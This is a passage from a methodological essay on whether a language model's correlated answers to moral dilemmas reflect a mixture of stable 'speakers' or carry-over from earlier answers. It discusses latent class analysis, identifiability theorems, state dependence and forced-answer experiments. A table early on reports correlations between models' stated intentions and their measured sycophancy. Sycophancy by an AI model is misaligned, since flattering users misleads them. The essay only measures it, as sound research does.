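Rozen and colleagues also compared presenting all 57 items at once with presenting them one after another, using the two Llama models. With assigned values, the distance stayed between 0.10 and 0.18 either way. With names or biographies, changing the format sometimes raised the distance and sometimes lowered it. They didn't report this comparison of correlations for the plain prompt.

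The closest 2026 test of whether being in the same conversation connects a model's answers compared stated intentions with behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a task, then had them do the task. The questionnaire and the task were either in one conversation or in two separate ones with the same temperature, random seed and system prompt. The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour within each model.

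| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative correlations in the last row mean that, within each model's own runs, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias tended to be followed by more bias. They do not show whether one model was more biased than another.

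If the runs had differed only in their random draws, both accounts would predict a correlation of zero between separate conversations. The +0.53 for honesty must therefore come from something the matched conversations shared, such as the system prompt, and can't be evidence of a speaker the model picked at random. For sycophancy, the drop of 0.54 shows that the link depended on both parts being in one conversation, which fits a lasting speaker, an agent that settles, or carry-over.

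When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Giving the models one of 30 character descriptions generally made their self-reports more stable, but it didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine. This is some evidence against a simple version of the speaker mixture, in which naming a speaker should determine both what the speaker says and does.

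Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave five models a long questionnaire, both whole and split into 12 short ones in separate calls. Splitting it changed the average scores considerably, but they didn't report correlations for the split version, so their comparison doesn't show whether the answers still went together.

### Other reasons for answers to agree

Supplied personas are the most serious confound in this literature because they account for so much of the variation in answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models profiles of 14,000 real survey respondents. The profiles explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the real people's. Repeated runs of the same profile produced only 12% as much variation as the profile left unexplained among people. The models' answers to 15 questions effectively had about five independent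 dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the people's answers. A study that supplies personas can therefore find strong correlations between answers while revealing almost nothing about what varies when the prompt stays the same.

Because a model's verdicts vary little between identical prompts, correlations between its verdicts on different dilemmas are hard to estimate. If the verdict is "permissible" in 99% of runs on each of two dilemmas, 400 runs will contain only about four exceptions on each, and the estimated correlation will depend on whether one or two runs contain exceptions on both. Raising the temperature produces more exceptions, but it also changes the probabilities under study.

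Models may also recognise a questionnaire and work out which answers belong together. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models on standard questionnaires about values and personality. On the personality questionnaire, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's scores, against about 9% expected by chance. When they reworded the items to make the traits less obvious, the figure fell to 24%. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, though this drop is less certain. They also measured how likely the models were to give various replies to everyday requests for help or advice, and there traits and values explained no more of the variation than expected by chance.

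The analysis used average scores for items, not correlations between runs. But a model that recognises two items as measures of kindness could match its second answer to its first within a run, without a lasting commitment to kindness. Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models, it raised the share of variation explained by the value from 42% to 61% on the original items but made no difference on the rewritten ones.

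Acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with statements, can have a similar effect. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.64 between an index of acquiescence and one of its two main scores. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that 67% of the pairs of scales they checked were too closely related to pass a standard test of whether they measured different things, compared with 33% in the human data. They suggest that a model may pick a rating early on and reuse it for similar-sounding items. The repeated ratings would look like a strong opinion but could reflect little more than a preference for a particular number, such as 4.

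Position bias can make verdicts correlate even if the model has no moral leaning. Suppose such a model picks whichever option comes first 80% of the time. If the experimenter lists "permissible" first throughout half of the runs and last throughout the other half, the verdicts on any two dilemmas will have a correlation of 0.36. Song and colleagues reversed the answer scale and averaged the results, which corrects for the bias in average scores. To measure correlations within a run, the experimenter should instead randomize the order separately for each dilemma, which removes this correlation.

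### A test with moral dilemmas

A suitable experiment would use newly written dilemmas and no assigned persona. Four might involve a conflict between keeping one's word and someone's welfare, and two might concern something unrelated, such as the treatment of animals. If moral outlooks explain the correlations, verdicts should correlate more strongly among the four than between the four and the other two. A general habit of approving or agreeing would make verdicts correlate across all six.

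The experimenter would first ask about each dilemma in separate runs and keep those where each verdict appears in, say, 20% to 80% of runs. This would exclude most dilemmas for many current assistants. The main experiment would then put all six dilemmas into each run, with the model, temperature and system prompt held constant. About half of the questions would ask whether an action is wrong and the rest whether it is permissible, so that a model that merely tended to say yes would contradict itself. A few fixed orders of the dilemmas would be enough. The experimenter would calculate correlations separately for each order, because changing the order could itself change the verdicts.

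With 400 runs per order, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.05. The experimenter could estimate how much correlation might arise by chance by repeatedly shuffling each column of verdicts between runs and recalculating. Comparing the joint runs with the original single-question runs would also show whether asking about the dilemmas together changed how often the model gave each verdict.

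The experiment would be worth repeating on people and on a base model, where the case for a speaker mixture is stronger. If a model's speakers come from human authors, verdicts that go together in people should also go together in the model. Verdicts on four dilemmas about promises might be only weakly related in both.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* comes close in its materials, which include 13 models, a dilemma about a broken promise and some prompts that assign no role. But it collected only three responses for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt, and it compares explanations across dilemmas, not verdicts within a run. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) has simulated managers rate six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. But it assigns each manager a profile and averages the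 six ratings into one score, which removes the pattern across dilemmas that the test would need.

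## Counting speakers with latent class analysis

A strong correlation between two verdicts suggests that something lasts for the whole run, but it doesn't show how many speakers there are or how sure each one is. Latent class analysis estimates both from the full pattern of verdicts in each run. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced the method in 1950, in research on American soldiers' attitudes during the Second World War.

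Lazarsfeld proposed that two answers can be correlated because the people giving them belong to different groups. In an example he later published with Neil Henry, 1,000 people say which of two magazines they read. Of those who read the first, 52% also read the second, compared with 28% of everyone else. Education explains the difference. Among the 500 people with more education, 80% read the first magazine, 60% read the second, and 48% read both, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.6. Among the other 500, the figures are 20%, 20% and 4%. So within each group, knowing that someone reads one magazine doesn't help to predict whether they read the other. Latent class analysis looks for groups with this property when nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to.

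### Fitting two speakers to three dilemmas

Each hidden group, or latent class, has a weight w(z) and a probability of saying "permissible" on each dilemma. For three dilemmas, the probability of a particular pattern of verdicts is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = Σ w(z) r₁(z) r₂(z) r₃(z)

where r₁(z) is the probability that a member of class z gives the observed verdict on the first dilemma, and so on. Multiplying the three probabilities is the assumption of local independence. The analyst chooses the number of classes, and a program searches for the weights and probabilities that make the observed verdicts most likely.

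Suppose an experimenter repeats the running example 2,000 times, and the verdicts exactly match what speakers A and B would produce on average. All three verdicts are "permissible" in 1,029 runs, two are in 168, one is in 117, and none are in 686. An agent that decides each verdict afresh would give three "permissible" verdicts in only about 411 runs.

The usual search method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess and repeats two steps. Suppose the guess is two classes of equal weight, whose runs give the verdict "permissible" with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 on every dilemma. In the first step, the program uses Bayes's rule to work out how likely each run is to belong to each class. A run with three "permissible" verdicts belongs to the first class with probability 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or 0.93. The probability is 0.70 for a run with two such verdicts, 0.30 for one and 0.07 for none.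 In the second step, the program treats these probabilities as partial memberships and recalculates each class's weight and verdict probabilities. The first class now contains the equivalent of 1,157 runs, so its weight becomes 0.578, and 90% of the verdicts in it are "permissible".

| Round | Weight of first class | "Permissible" in first class | "Permissible" in second class |
|---|---|---|---|
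| Starting guess | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.903 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.589 | 0.953 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.953 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.598 | 0.951 | 0.052 |

With further rounds, the estimates approach 0.6, 0.95 and 0.05, the true values for A and B. The method estimates the speakers' confidence rather than assuming it. A class counts as confident for this question if its estimated probabilities are near 0 or 1, so a class at 0.65 does not count.

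The result of the search depends on the starting guesses. If both classes start with the same probabilities, every run fits both equally well, and the program never separates them. Other starting guesses can lead to a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so analysts try many. In a typical example of current practice, *Beverage Co-Consumption Profiles, Sleep, and Fatigue in Professional Army Personnel* fitted one to five classes from 20 random starts each, then refitted the chosen solution from 100 starts.

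### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never makes the best fit worse, so analysts charge a price for it. The most common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of runs and L is the probability of the observed verdicts under the fitted model. The lowest BIC wins. In the running example, going from one class to two adds four parameters. With 100 runs, this costs 4 ln 100, or about 18 points, and the better fit gains about 158. Two speakers as confident as A and B would therefore be very easy to find.

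A few hundred runs would not be enough for latent class analysis to detect hesitant speakers. Two speakers of equal weight who say "permissible" with probabilities 0.70 and 0.48 produce verdicts that are almost unrelated, and the BIC would favour two classes only after roughly 4,500 runs. A one-class result from a few hundred runs is therefore strong evidence against lasting, confident speakers who disagree about these dilemmas, but hardly any evidence against hesitant ones.

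### How many dilemmas each run needs

With two dilemmas, a run can end in four patterns of verdicts. Their frequencies add up to 1, so only three of them are independent. A two-class model has five parameters (one weight and four probabilities), so many pairs of speakers will fit the data equally well. For example, speakers with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 who say "permissible" with probabilities 0.989 and 0.103 produce the same pattern frequencies as A and B on any two dilemmas. A third dilemma distinguishes the two pairs, because all three verdicts would be "permissible" in 0.532 of runs with the new pair and 0.514 with A and B.

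Three dilemmas give seven numbers, and a model with two classes has exactly seven parameters. That is enough to recover the speakers, but it leaves almost no way to test whether there are two. A perfect fit means little here, as when a straight line fits two points. With four dilemmas, the data give 15 numbers and the two-class model has nine parameters, so the model can fail to fit the data.

Counting parameters isn't always a safe guide. Three classes and four dilemmas have 14 parameters, one fewer than the 15 numbers available. But the statistician Leo Goodman found in 1974 that infinitely many sets of three classes can produce the same data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, explain that changing the 14 parameters can move the pattern frequencies in only 13 independent directions.

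A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal gives a better guide. For each of three questions, we write down one row per class containing the probabilities of each answer. The Kruskal rank of the question is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted combination of the others. If there are r classes and

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

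then only one set of weights and probabilities fits, apart from the names of the classes. (The data can't show which class to call A.) For A and B, the rows on each dilemma are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). Neither is a multiple of the other, so each dilemma has rank 2, and the total is 6, exactly what two classes need.

Kruskal's theorem covers three questions, but Allman and colleagues extend it by bundling. Two yes-or-no dilemmas together have four possible patterns of verdicts, and an analyst can treat them as one question with four answers. Five dilemmas make two such bundles and a single dilemma, with ranks of up to 3, 3 and 2 for three classes. The total of 8 meets the condition. In general, they proved that p yes-or-no questions are enough for r classes if

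p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The result is generic, which means that it can fail only for exceptional combinations of parameters that a random choice would have zero probability of hitting. It also assumes that the analyst already knows the number of classes.

If the experimenter repeats one question, or if each speaker's probability is the same for every dilemma, Vandermeulen and Scott's rule of 2m − 1 answers for m speakers applies instead. The rule has no exceptions, but the number of answers it requires grows much faster with m.

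| Speakers | Different dilemmas per run (generic) | Repeats of one question per run (always enough) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 16 | 9 | 31 |

Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020), in *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations*, say that requiring 2m − 1 answers is probably pessimistic in practice, because two or three can be enough when the components are sufficiently distinct. With yes-or-no verdicts, however, two answers are enough only if there are two speakers and neither has any doubt.

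Offering more answer options helps more. In *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) proved that if any k of the speakers have linearly independent answer probabilities, n answers are enough for m speakers when 2m − 1 ≤ (k − 1)n. For yes-or-no verdicts, k is 2, which gives the earlier rule of 2m − 1 answers. With four options, such as "clearly wrong", "probably wrong", "probably fine" and "clearly fine", k can be 4. Five speakers would then need three answers per run instead of nine, and earlier answers would have less opportunity to influence later ones.

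### When the speakers agree

A dilemma helps to identify the speaker only if the speakers would answer it differently. By Bayes's rule, when A and B disagree as they do in the running example, a "permissible" verdict multiplies the odds that A is speaking by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If both would excuse a white lie with probability 0.9, either verdict on the lie leaves the odds unchanged, because "permissible" multiplies them by 0.9/0.9 and "impermissible" by 0.1/0.1.

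The two rows for the white lie are identical, so its Kruskal rank is 1. If the lie replaces one of the three dilemmas, the total falls to 5 and Kruskal's condition fails, because only two of the three questions now help identify the speaker.

Agreement of this kind is one of the exceptions to the generic results. It has zero probability if the parameters are picked at random, but moral opinions aren't random, and people who disagree about promises mostly agree about running over pedestrians. Near-agreement is also a problem because it makes the estimates very imprecise. It helps to leave out dilemmas on which a model almost always gives the same verdict, but even a dilemma with a 59–41 split may not be useful, since A and B might both be undecided about it, each giving the more common verdict with a probability of 0.59.

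### Groups or a sliding scale

Even a well-fitting set of classes may not correspond to separate kinds of speaker. The speakers might instead differ by degree, from very strict to very permissive, with no natural gaps. The simplest latent trait model of this sort is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability of "permissible" as

e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

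where θ is how permissive the speaker is and b is how hard the action is to excuse. Two classes can be two points on this scale. If b is 0, A has a θ of about 2.94 and B has a θ of about −2.94.

Correlations alone can't show whether answers come from distinct groups or from positions on a continuous scale. For answers given as numbers, psychologists have known since at least *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994) that a model with hidden groups and a model with hidden traits can imply the same correlations. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile* (2011) adds that the two kinds of model generally give different results when fitted to the complete distribution of answers. The full table of answer patterns therefore contains information that the pairwise correlations leave out.

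In 1991 Bruce Lindsay, Clifford Clogg and John Grego showed that about half as many classes as questions can fit yes-or-no answers as well as a Rasch model whose trait can have any distribution, even a smooth one with infinitely many values. Suppose a model's speakers are spread evenly over every probability of saying "permissible" from 0 to 1, so that they don't form distinct kinds, and each speaker keeps one probability for all dilemmas. With three dilemmas, two equal classes with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21 would produce exactly the same data. With five dilemmas, three classes would, at 0.89, 0.50 and 0.11.

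The imitation doesn't work as well in the other direction. If the truth is just A and B, with the same two probabilities on every dilemma, four verdicts per run are enough to rule out every other mixture, including a smooth scale. Let θ now stand for a speaker's probability of saying "permissible", and consider the average over all speakers of

(θ − 0.95)² (θ − 0.05)²

This average depends only on the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and θ⁴, which are all determined by the frequencies of patterns of four verdicts. For A and B, it is zero. Since squares are never negative, the average can be zero only if every speaker is at exactly 0.95 or 0.05. Vandermeulen and Scott proved that, in general, 2m answers rule out every alternative to m speakers, however many speakers the alternative has. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher call a mixture like this "determined".

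This suggests a check by refitting the classes as the number of dilemmas increases. The count should stay at two if the speakers come in two kinds, and it should tend to grow if they lie along a scale. The check needs a lot of data, because with a limited number of runs the BIC will eventually stop adding classes either way. It also can't distinguish speakers at exactly 0.95 from a tight cluster around it. That last limit hardly matters for the question about confidence, because speakers on a scale are still confident if nearly all of them are at the two ends.

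### Carry-over and changes of speaker

More seriously, an agent that settles can produce the same verdicts as A and B, so the analysis returns the same two classes. Latent class analysis assumes that a class exists and estimates what it would be like, but it doesn't test when in a run the class formed.

Carry-over can also produce classes when nothing settles, as in the Pólya urn that nearly matches A and B. With three dilemmas, two classes fit its verdicts exactly. Their weights are 0.59 and 0.41, and their probabilities of answering "permissible" are 0.96 and 0.06, so an analyst would report two confident speakers. With five dilemmas, the exact fit has three classes, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.51 and weights of 0.526, 0.347 and 0.127. The analyst would then report two confident speakers and an uncertain one, although a single rule for reinforcing earlier answers produced all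 of the verdicts.

Runs with evenly divided verdicts are some evidence of carry-over. With six dilemmas, the urn would split three against three in 3.3% of runs, and A and B would do so in 0.2%. In 400 runs, that is about 13 even splits from the urn and one from A and B. But the obvious response to 13 such runs is to add a class of undecided speakers, which would hide the carry-over.

Statisticians who study people have the same problem. In *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis*, Lee, Jung and Park (2020) explain that when answers remain related within a class, the model fits badly and the criteria for choosing the number of classes become misleading, usually favouring too many classes. One remedy is to add correlations between particular answers to the model. They warn that this often makes the model unidentifiable or its estimates very unstable,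 because those correlations are hard to distinguish from the ones that the classes explain.

One version of the method assumes that the extra correlations are probably close to zero but lets the data override this. In simulations with two equal classes and ten yes-or-no questions, it reliably detected an extra correlation of 0.8 with at least 300 respondents, provided the assumption was not too strong. A correlation of 0.5 took at least 500 respondents, and one of 0.2 was not reliably detected even with 1,000. Mild carry-over between two dilemmas could therefore go unnoticed in an experiment with several hundred runs.

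Local independence can fail for reasons other than carry-over. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that even language models with no memory between questions can violate it if two questions depend on a shared factor that the analysis leaves out. For instance, two dilemmas about promises might both involve someone who is dying, and speakers who agree about promises might disagree about what we owe to the dying. Four classes could then reasonably describe the speakers, but two of the differences between the classes would have nothing to do with promises.

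A speaker might also change partway through a run. Suppose every speaker is as confident as A or B, but before each new dilemma there is an even chance that the model draws the speaker again. With three dilemmas, two classes still fit perfectly. Their weights are right, and so are their probabilities on the middle dilemma, 0.95 and 0.05. But on the first and third dilemmas, their probabilities are 0.77 and 0.32. The analyst would conclude that the speakers are sure about the middle dilemma and hesitant about the other two, even though a confident speaker gave every verdict.

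This happens because, once we know which speaker answered the middle dilemma, the verdicts before and after it are unrelated. The fitted classes are therefore the possible speakers at the middle dilemma. Changing the order of the dilemmas would reveal the mistake, because the speakers would seem sure about whichever dilemma was in the middle.

A hidden Markov model handles this case by letting the hidden speaker change from one answer to the next according to fixed probabilities. Allman and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no answers, 2r − 1 consecutive answers are enough to identify a model with r hidden states for almost all parameter values. Two speakers therefore require three answers, no more than ordinary latent class analysis needs, but each speaker must keep the same answer probabilities throughout. Fitting both models to longer runs would show whether the same speaker tends to persist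 across answers. A low rate of switching would support the speaker mixture, but if the speaker changed at almost every question, the mixture would be hard to distinguish from an agent that decides afresh each time.

### Studies of language models

No published study appears to have fitted latent classes to one model's repeated moral verdicts. The closest research either groups different models or examines speakers that the researchers supplied.

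In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) looked for types of moral reasoning across 39 models. The survey had five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to restrict people's autonomy for the good of society. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one of 100 sets of answers to all five questions. The available sets changed from round to round in a way that forced trade-offs, much as changing prices do for shoppers. Seror could then test whether a model's choices fit one stable ranking of all possible answers.

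Seven of the 39 models came closer to such a ranking than 95% of simulated random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have done so. The seven included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. Their choices were at least somewhat consistent from one round to the next, which is evidence against a mixture of speakers with sharply opposed rankings. The other 32 models might contain such speakers, but they might also have chosen carelessly, or their preferred option might not have been among the 100 offered.

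Seror then mixed choices from the seven models into 500 artificial datasets and sorted the models into types whose combined choices were consistent. Each pair of models fell into the same type between 24% and 48% of the time. This clustering treats each model as a single respondent, so it doesn't show how many speakers are inside any one model.

The sorting method could be more useful here if someone applied it to a single model. Each of the 161 rounds already contains answers to five moral questions given together, and the smallest number of stable rankings that could explain all the rounds would be a rough count of speakers. That count would need to be compared with the count for random choices, because a large enough set of rankings can explain even random answers.

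Some studies test whether a model answers steadily when it is given one speaker to play, which bears on the claim that each speaker in the mixture is confident. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, fitted a Rasch model with four answer categories to survey responses from 6,245 Korean adults. The 14 items were about whether people could carry out tasks on a computer or mobile device without help. Song and Hong then gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b descriptions of 1,300 people who together matched the population in age, education, region and sex. The model answered as each person, with every item in a separate request.

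Song and Hong generated the answers three times for 200 of these personas. The answers varied between repetitions 0.38 times as much as the human Rasch model implied for the computer items, and 0.34 times as much for the mobile items. They conclude that the language model's answers were more predictable from the persona than people's answers are from their level of skill. By a separate measure of fit, the answers to 12 of the 14 items were also more regular than the Rasch model predicts.

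This is some evidence for confident speakers, because little variation was left once the prompt had fixed who was speaking. But the comparison with people is weaker than it seems. A Rasch model fitted to one answer per person and item can't separate an individual's wavering from differences between people with the same overall skill. Even if each of those people gave the same answer every time, the model would still imply plenty of variation at their skill level. Song and Hong had no repeated answers from people to settle this. The items also concern skills, and people have less reason to be torn about those than about a moral dilemma.

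The design shows how strongly a prompt can create the appearance of hidden classes. Each item had its own request, so no answer could influence another, and local independence held exactly once the persona was fixed. Yet answers to the items were about as consistent with one another as they were in people, with a Cronbach's α of around 0.94. Since only the persona descriptions connected the answers, a latent class analysis would recover groups of personas. Suchecki and Florès similarly found that their synthetic respondents answered attitude questions as if applying a simple rule to a few details in the profile.

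The personas' answers were also consistent without being extreme. People chose the lowest category, "not at all", in 21.5% of answers about computers, while the model did so in 0.2%. Even when a persona's description included not having used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest category for only 17% of the computer items and the second lowest for 75%. People who reported the same thing chose the lowest category in 78% of their answers. In a moral survey with four categories, an analyst who counted only extreme answers as confident would therefore miss speakers who consistently give mild ones.

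How steady a persona is depends heavily on the model. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer a standard moral values questionnaire while playing various characters. Robustness, which measures how little the scores vary when a model plays the same character again, differed between models by more than a factor of ten, and the model's family explained almost all of the difference. Susceptibility, which measures how much the scores change from one character to another, varied much less, with the most susceptible model only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. Because robustness varies so much, a latent class study would have to estimate the speakers' confidence separately for each model.

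## Whether a speaker exists before the answer is written

Latent class analysis may find two confident classes in a model's verdicts, but it can't show when they formed. A speaker might have existed before the first verdict, or the first verdict might have made later ones more likely to agree with it. Economists face the same problem with people and can't resolve it from records of behavior alone. With a language model whose only memory is the text of the conversation, an experimenter can write the first verdict and see how it affects the second.

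### Lasting differences and the effects of past choices

People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed later. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished two explanations. Unemployment may itself harm a person's prospects, for instance because they miss out on work experience, so that an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would do better. Heckman called this true state dependence. Alternatively, people may differ from the start in ways nobody has measured, and past unemployment predicts future unemployment only because it is a sign of those differences. Heckman called this spurious state dependence. A temporary programme that keeps people in work reduces unemployment for years afterwards if the first explanation is right, but has no lasting effect if the second is.

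Heckman described four schemes in which each person has an urn of red and black balls, and drawing a red ball means that the event happens. Each scheme has a counterpart in a run of moral verdicts.

| Each person's urn | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| The same mix for everyone, which never changes | An agent that decides afresh |
| A different mix for each person, which never changes | Speakers who last for the whole run |
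| The same mix at first, but drawing red adds more red balls | Carry-over from verdicts already written |
| The same mix at first, but balls change at random whatever the person draws | A speaker who changes partway through a run |

Past outcomes predict future ones in every scheme but the first. To tell the schemes apart, Heckman followed the same people over time. Among married women past their childbearing years, he found that past employment made current employment more likely, even after he allowed for lasting differences between the women. Methods that dealt poorly with those differences greatly overstated the effect.

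Such conclusions depend on assumptions about how people differ, as the exact match between Pólya's urn and a crowd of fixed speakers would suggest. Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, gives each person two potential outcomes for each period: whether they would have a job if they had one in the previous period, and whether they would if they hadn't. We can observe only one of these outcomes. Torgovitsky proved that, without further assumptions, employment histories cannot rule out either that the past has no effect or that it accounts for all of the persistence. By also assuming stability over time, he estimated that unemployment itself accounted for at least 30–40% of the four-month persistence in unemployment among American men with a high-school education.

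### Forcing the first verdict

An experimenter can give a language model a different past, which nobody can do for a worker. The experimenter asks about the promise, writes "permissible" as the model's answer in one copy of the conversation and "impermissible" in another, then asks about the lie in both. The model's answers about the lie are both of Torgovitsky's potential outcomes.

This is so informative because the text so far determines the network's internal state, as Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The software may store intermediate results to save time, but the text determines those too. So when the network computes the second verdict, it makes no difference whether the sampling program drew the first verdict or the experimenter typed it:

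P(second verdict | first verdict sampled as x) = P(second verdict | first verdict forced to be x)

This follows from how the software works, so it needs no experiment. (The sampling program's random seed may fix all its draws in advance, but the draw for the second verdict is unrelated to the draw for the first, so the seed can't connect them.)

The equality would fail if a speaker were chosen at the start and stored somewhere. If the model generates "permissible", that is evidence that speaker A is answering, but a "permissible" typed by the experimenter is not, because the experimenter would have typed it whichever speaker was stored. The table gives the probability that the second verdict is "permissible" in the running example, assuming that the stored speaker ignores what the experimenter typed.

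| What connects the verdicts | After a sampled "permissible" or "impermissible" | After a forced "permissible" or "impermissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (agent that decides afresh) | 0.59 or 0.59 | 0.59 or 0.59 |
| A stored speaker, A or B | 0.92 or 0.12 | 0.59 or 0.59 |
| Only the text | 0.92 or 0.12 | 0.92 or 0.12 |

A model that reads only the visible text can't show the behavior in the second row. If its verdicts are correlated across runs of the same prompt, all of the correlation must come from the written text.

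An experimenter can therefore work out the natural correlation without collecting any natural pairs of verdicts. Let a be the probability of "permissible" on the lie after "permissible" on the promise, and b the probability after "impermissible". If m₁ and m₂ are the overall frequencies of "permissible" on the two dilemmas, the covariance is m₁(1 − m₁)(a − b), and so

correlation = (a − b) × √[m₁(1 − m₁) / (m₂(1 − m₂))]

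When both dilemmas split in the same proportions, the square root is 1 and the correlation equals the size of the shift. In the running example the shift is 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80, the same correlation that the weights and opinions of A and B imply.

The forced text has to match what the model would have written. If the model normally explains its verdicts, the explanation also affects what follows, and forcing a bare "permissible" leaves out that effect. The experimenter could instead collect whole first replies from ordinary runs and paste them into new conversations.

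### When something else is stored

The equality holds for all the text that the network reads, which may include reasoning that the model writes before it answers and that the user cannot see. Suppose this reasoning shows that speaker A is answering, but A gives one of its rare "impermissible" verdicts. The next verdict is "permissible" with probability 0.95 if the software keeps the reasoning, but only 0.12 if it deletes the reasoning and leaves the verdict. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) say in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns, so a choice made in the reasoning is lost unless the reply reveals it.

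Private notes are another exception. Some systems keep a block of text that the user never sees and insert it into the prompt at every turn. A note reading "I take promises very seriously" would act as a stored speaker.

Prompts can also vary between runs without the experimenter's knowledge, for instance when the date, a user profile or the provider's instructions change. Such differences could produce a correlation between verdicts even if no verdict influenced the next one, and forcing the first verdict would then have no effect on the second. A natural correlation larger than the forced one therefore suggests that something differed between runs before the first verdict. This check is useful for a commercial service whose full prompt is hidden.

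### One changed word in 22 models

The largest experiment with forced answers is in Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026). It covers 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, including three base models. The experiment uses six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 things in four domains: activities, foods, animals and social groups. For example, two of the questions are whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, and two others are whether most politicians are honest and whether most are competent. The six questions about each thing form 30 ordered pairs, for a total of 3,600.

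In the main prompt, Armstrong told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong then wrote the model's first answer for it, either "Yes" or "No", so the two versions of the conversation differed in exactly one token. Armstrong read the probabilities for the second answer directly from the network. The coupling is defined as the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after a forced "Yes", minus the log-odds after a forced "No". A positive coupling means that the model is more likely to answer "Yes" to the second question after a "Yes" than after a "No".

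The table gives the average size of the change in the probability of "Yes", ignoring its direction, and the share of pairs with a positive coupling.

| Model | Average change in probability | Pairs with positive coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.15 | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.09 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.09 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.09 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.22 | 18% |
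| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.06 | 36% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned | 0.71 | 100% |

Apart from the tiny Qwen3 model, the average shifts ranged from 0.06 to 0.22. If the answers to both questions were evenly split, these shifts would imply correlations of the same size, far below the 0.80 of speakers A and B. But they probably understate the shifts that evenly split dilemmas would produce. In about two-thirds of the pairs on which Armstrong evaluated the instruction-tuned models, the model was at least 99% sure of its answer to the second question when that question was asked alone, so the probability had little room to move. There is also no reason to expect a single outlook to connect most opinions about chess or tomatoes as tightly as it might connect opinions about promises.

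Negative couplings can be coherent. For example, someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable. A person's opinions would produce both positive and negative couplings, whereas a habit of repeating "Yes" would make them all positive, as in the smallest Qwen3 model.

Forcing also helps when a model's verdicts hardly vary, because an experimenter can write the rare verdict into half of the conversations. Such an effect matters little in ordinary use, however. If the first question splits 99–1, the second splits 59–41 and the shift is 0.22, the formula gives a natural correlation of only about 0.04.

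Armstrong lists as a limitation that the first answers were inserted, not generated. For one-word answers this matters less than it may seem, because the same word in the same place puts the network in the same state. The main weakness is that the model would almost never give some of the inserted answers, such as "No" to whether chess is a game, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

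Armstrong also looked inside the network for what carries the effect. At each token, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers. Subtracting the state after a forced "No" from the state after a forced "Yes" gives a direction, which is a pattern of change in those numbers. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be. Armstrong tested this on things that had not been used to set up the analysis, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model.

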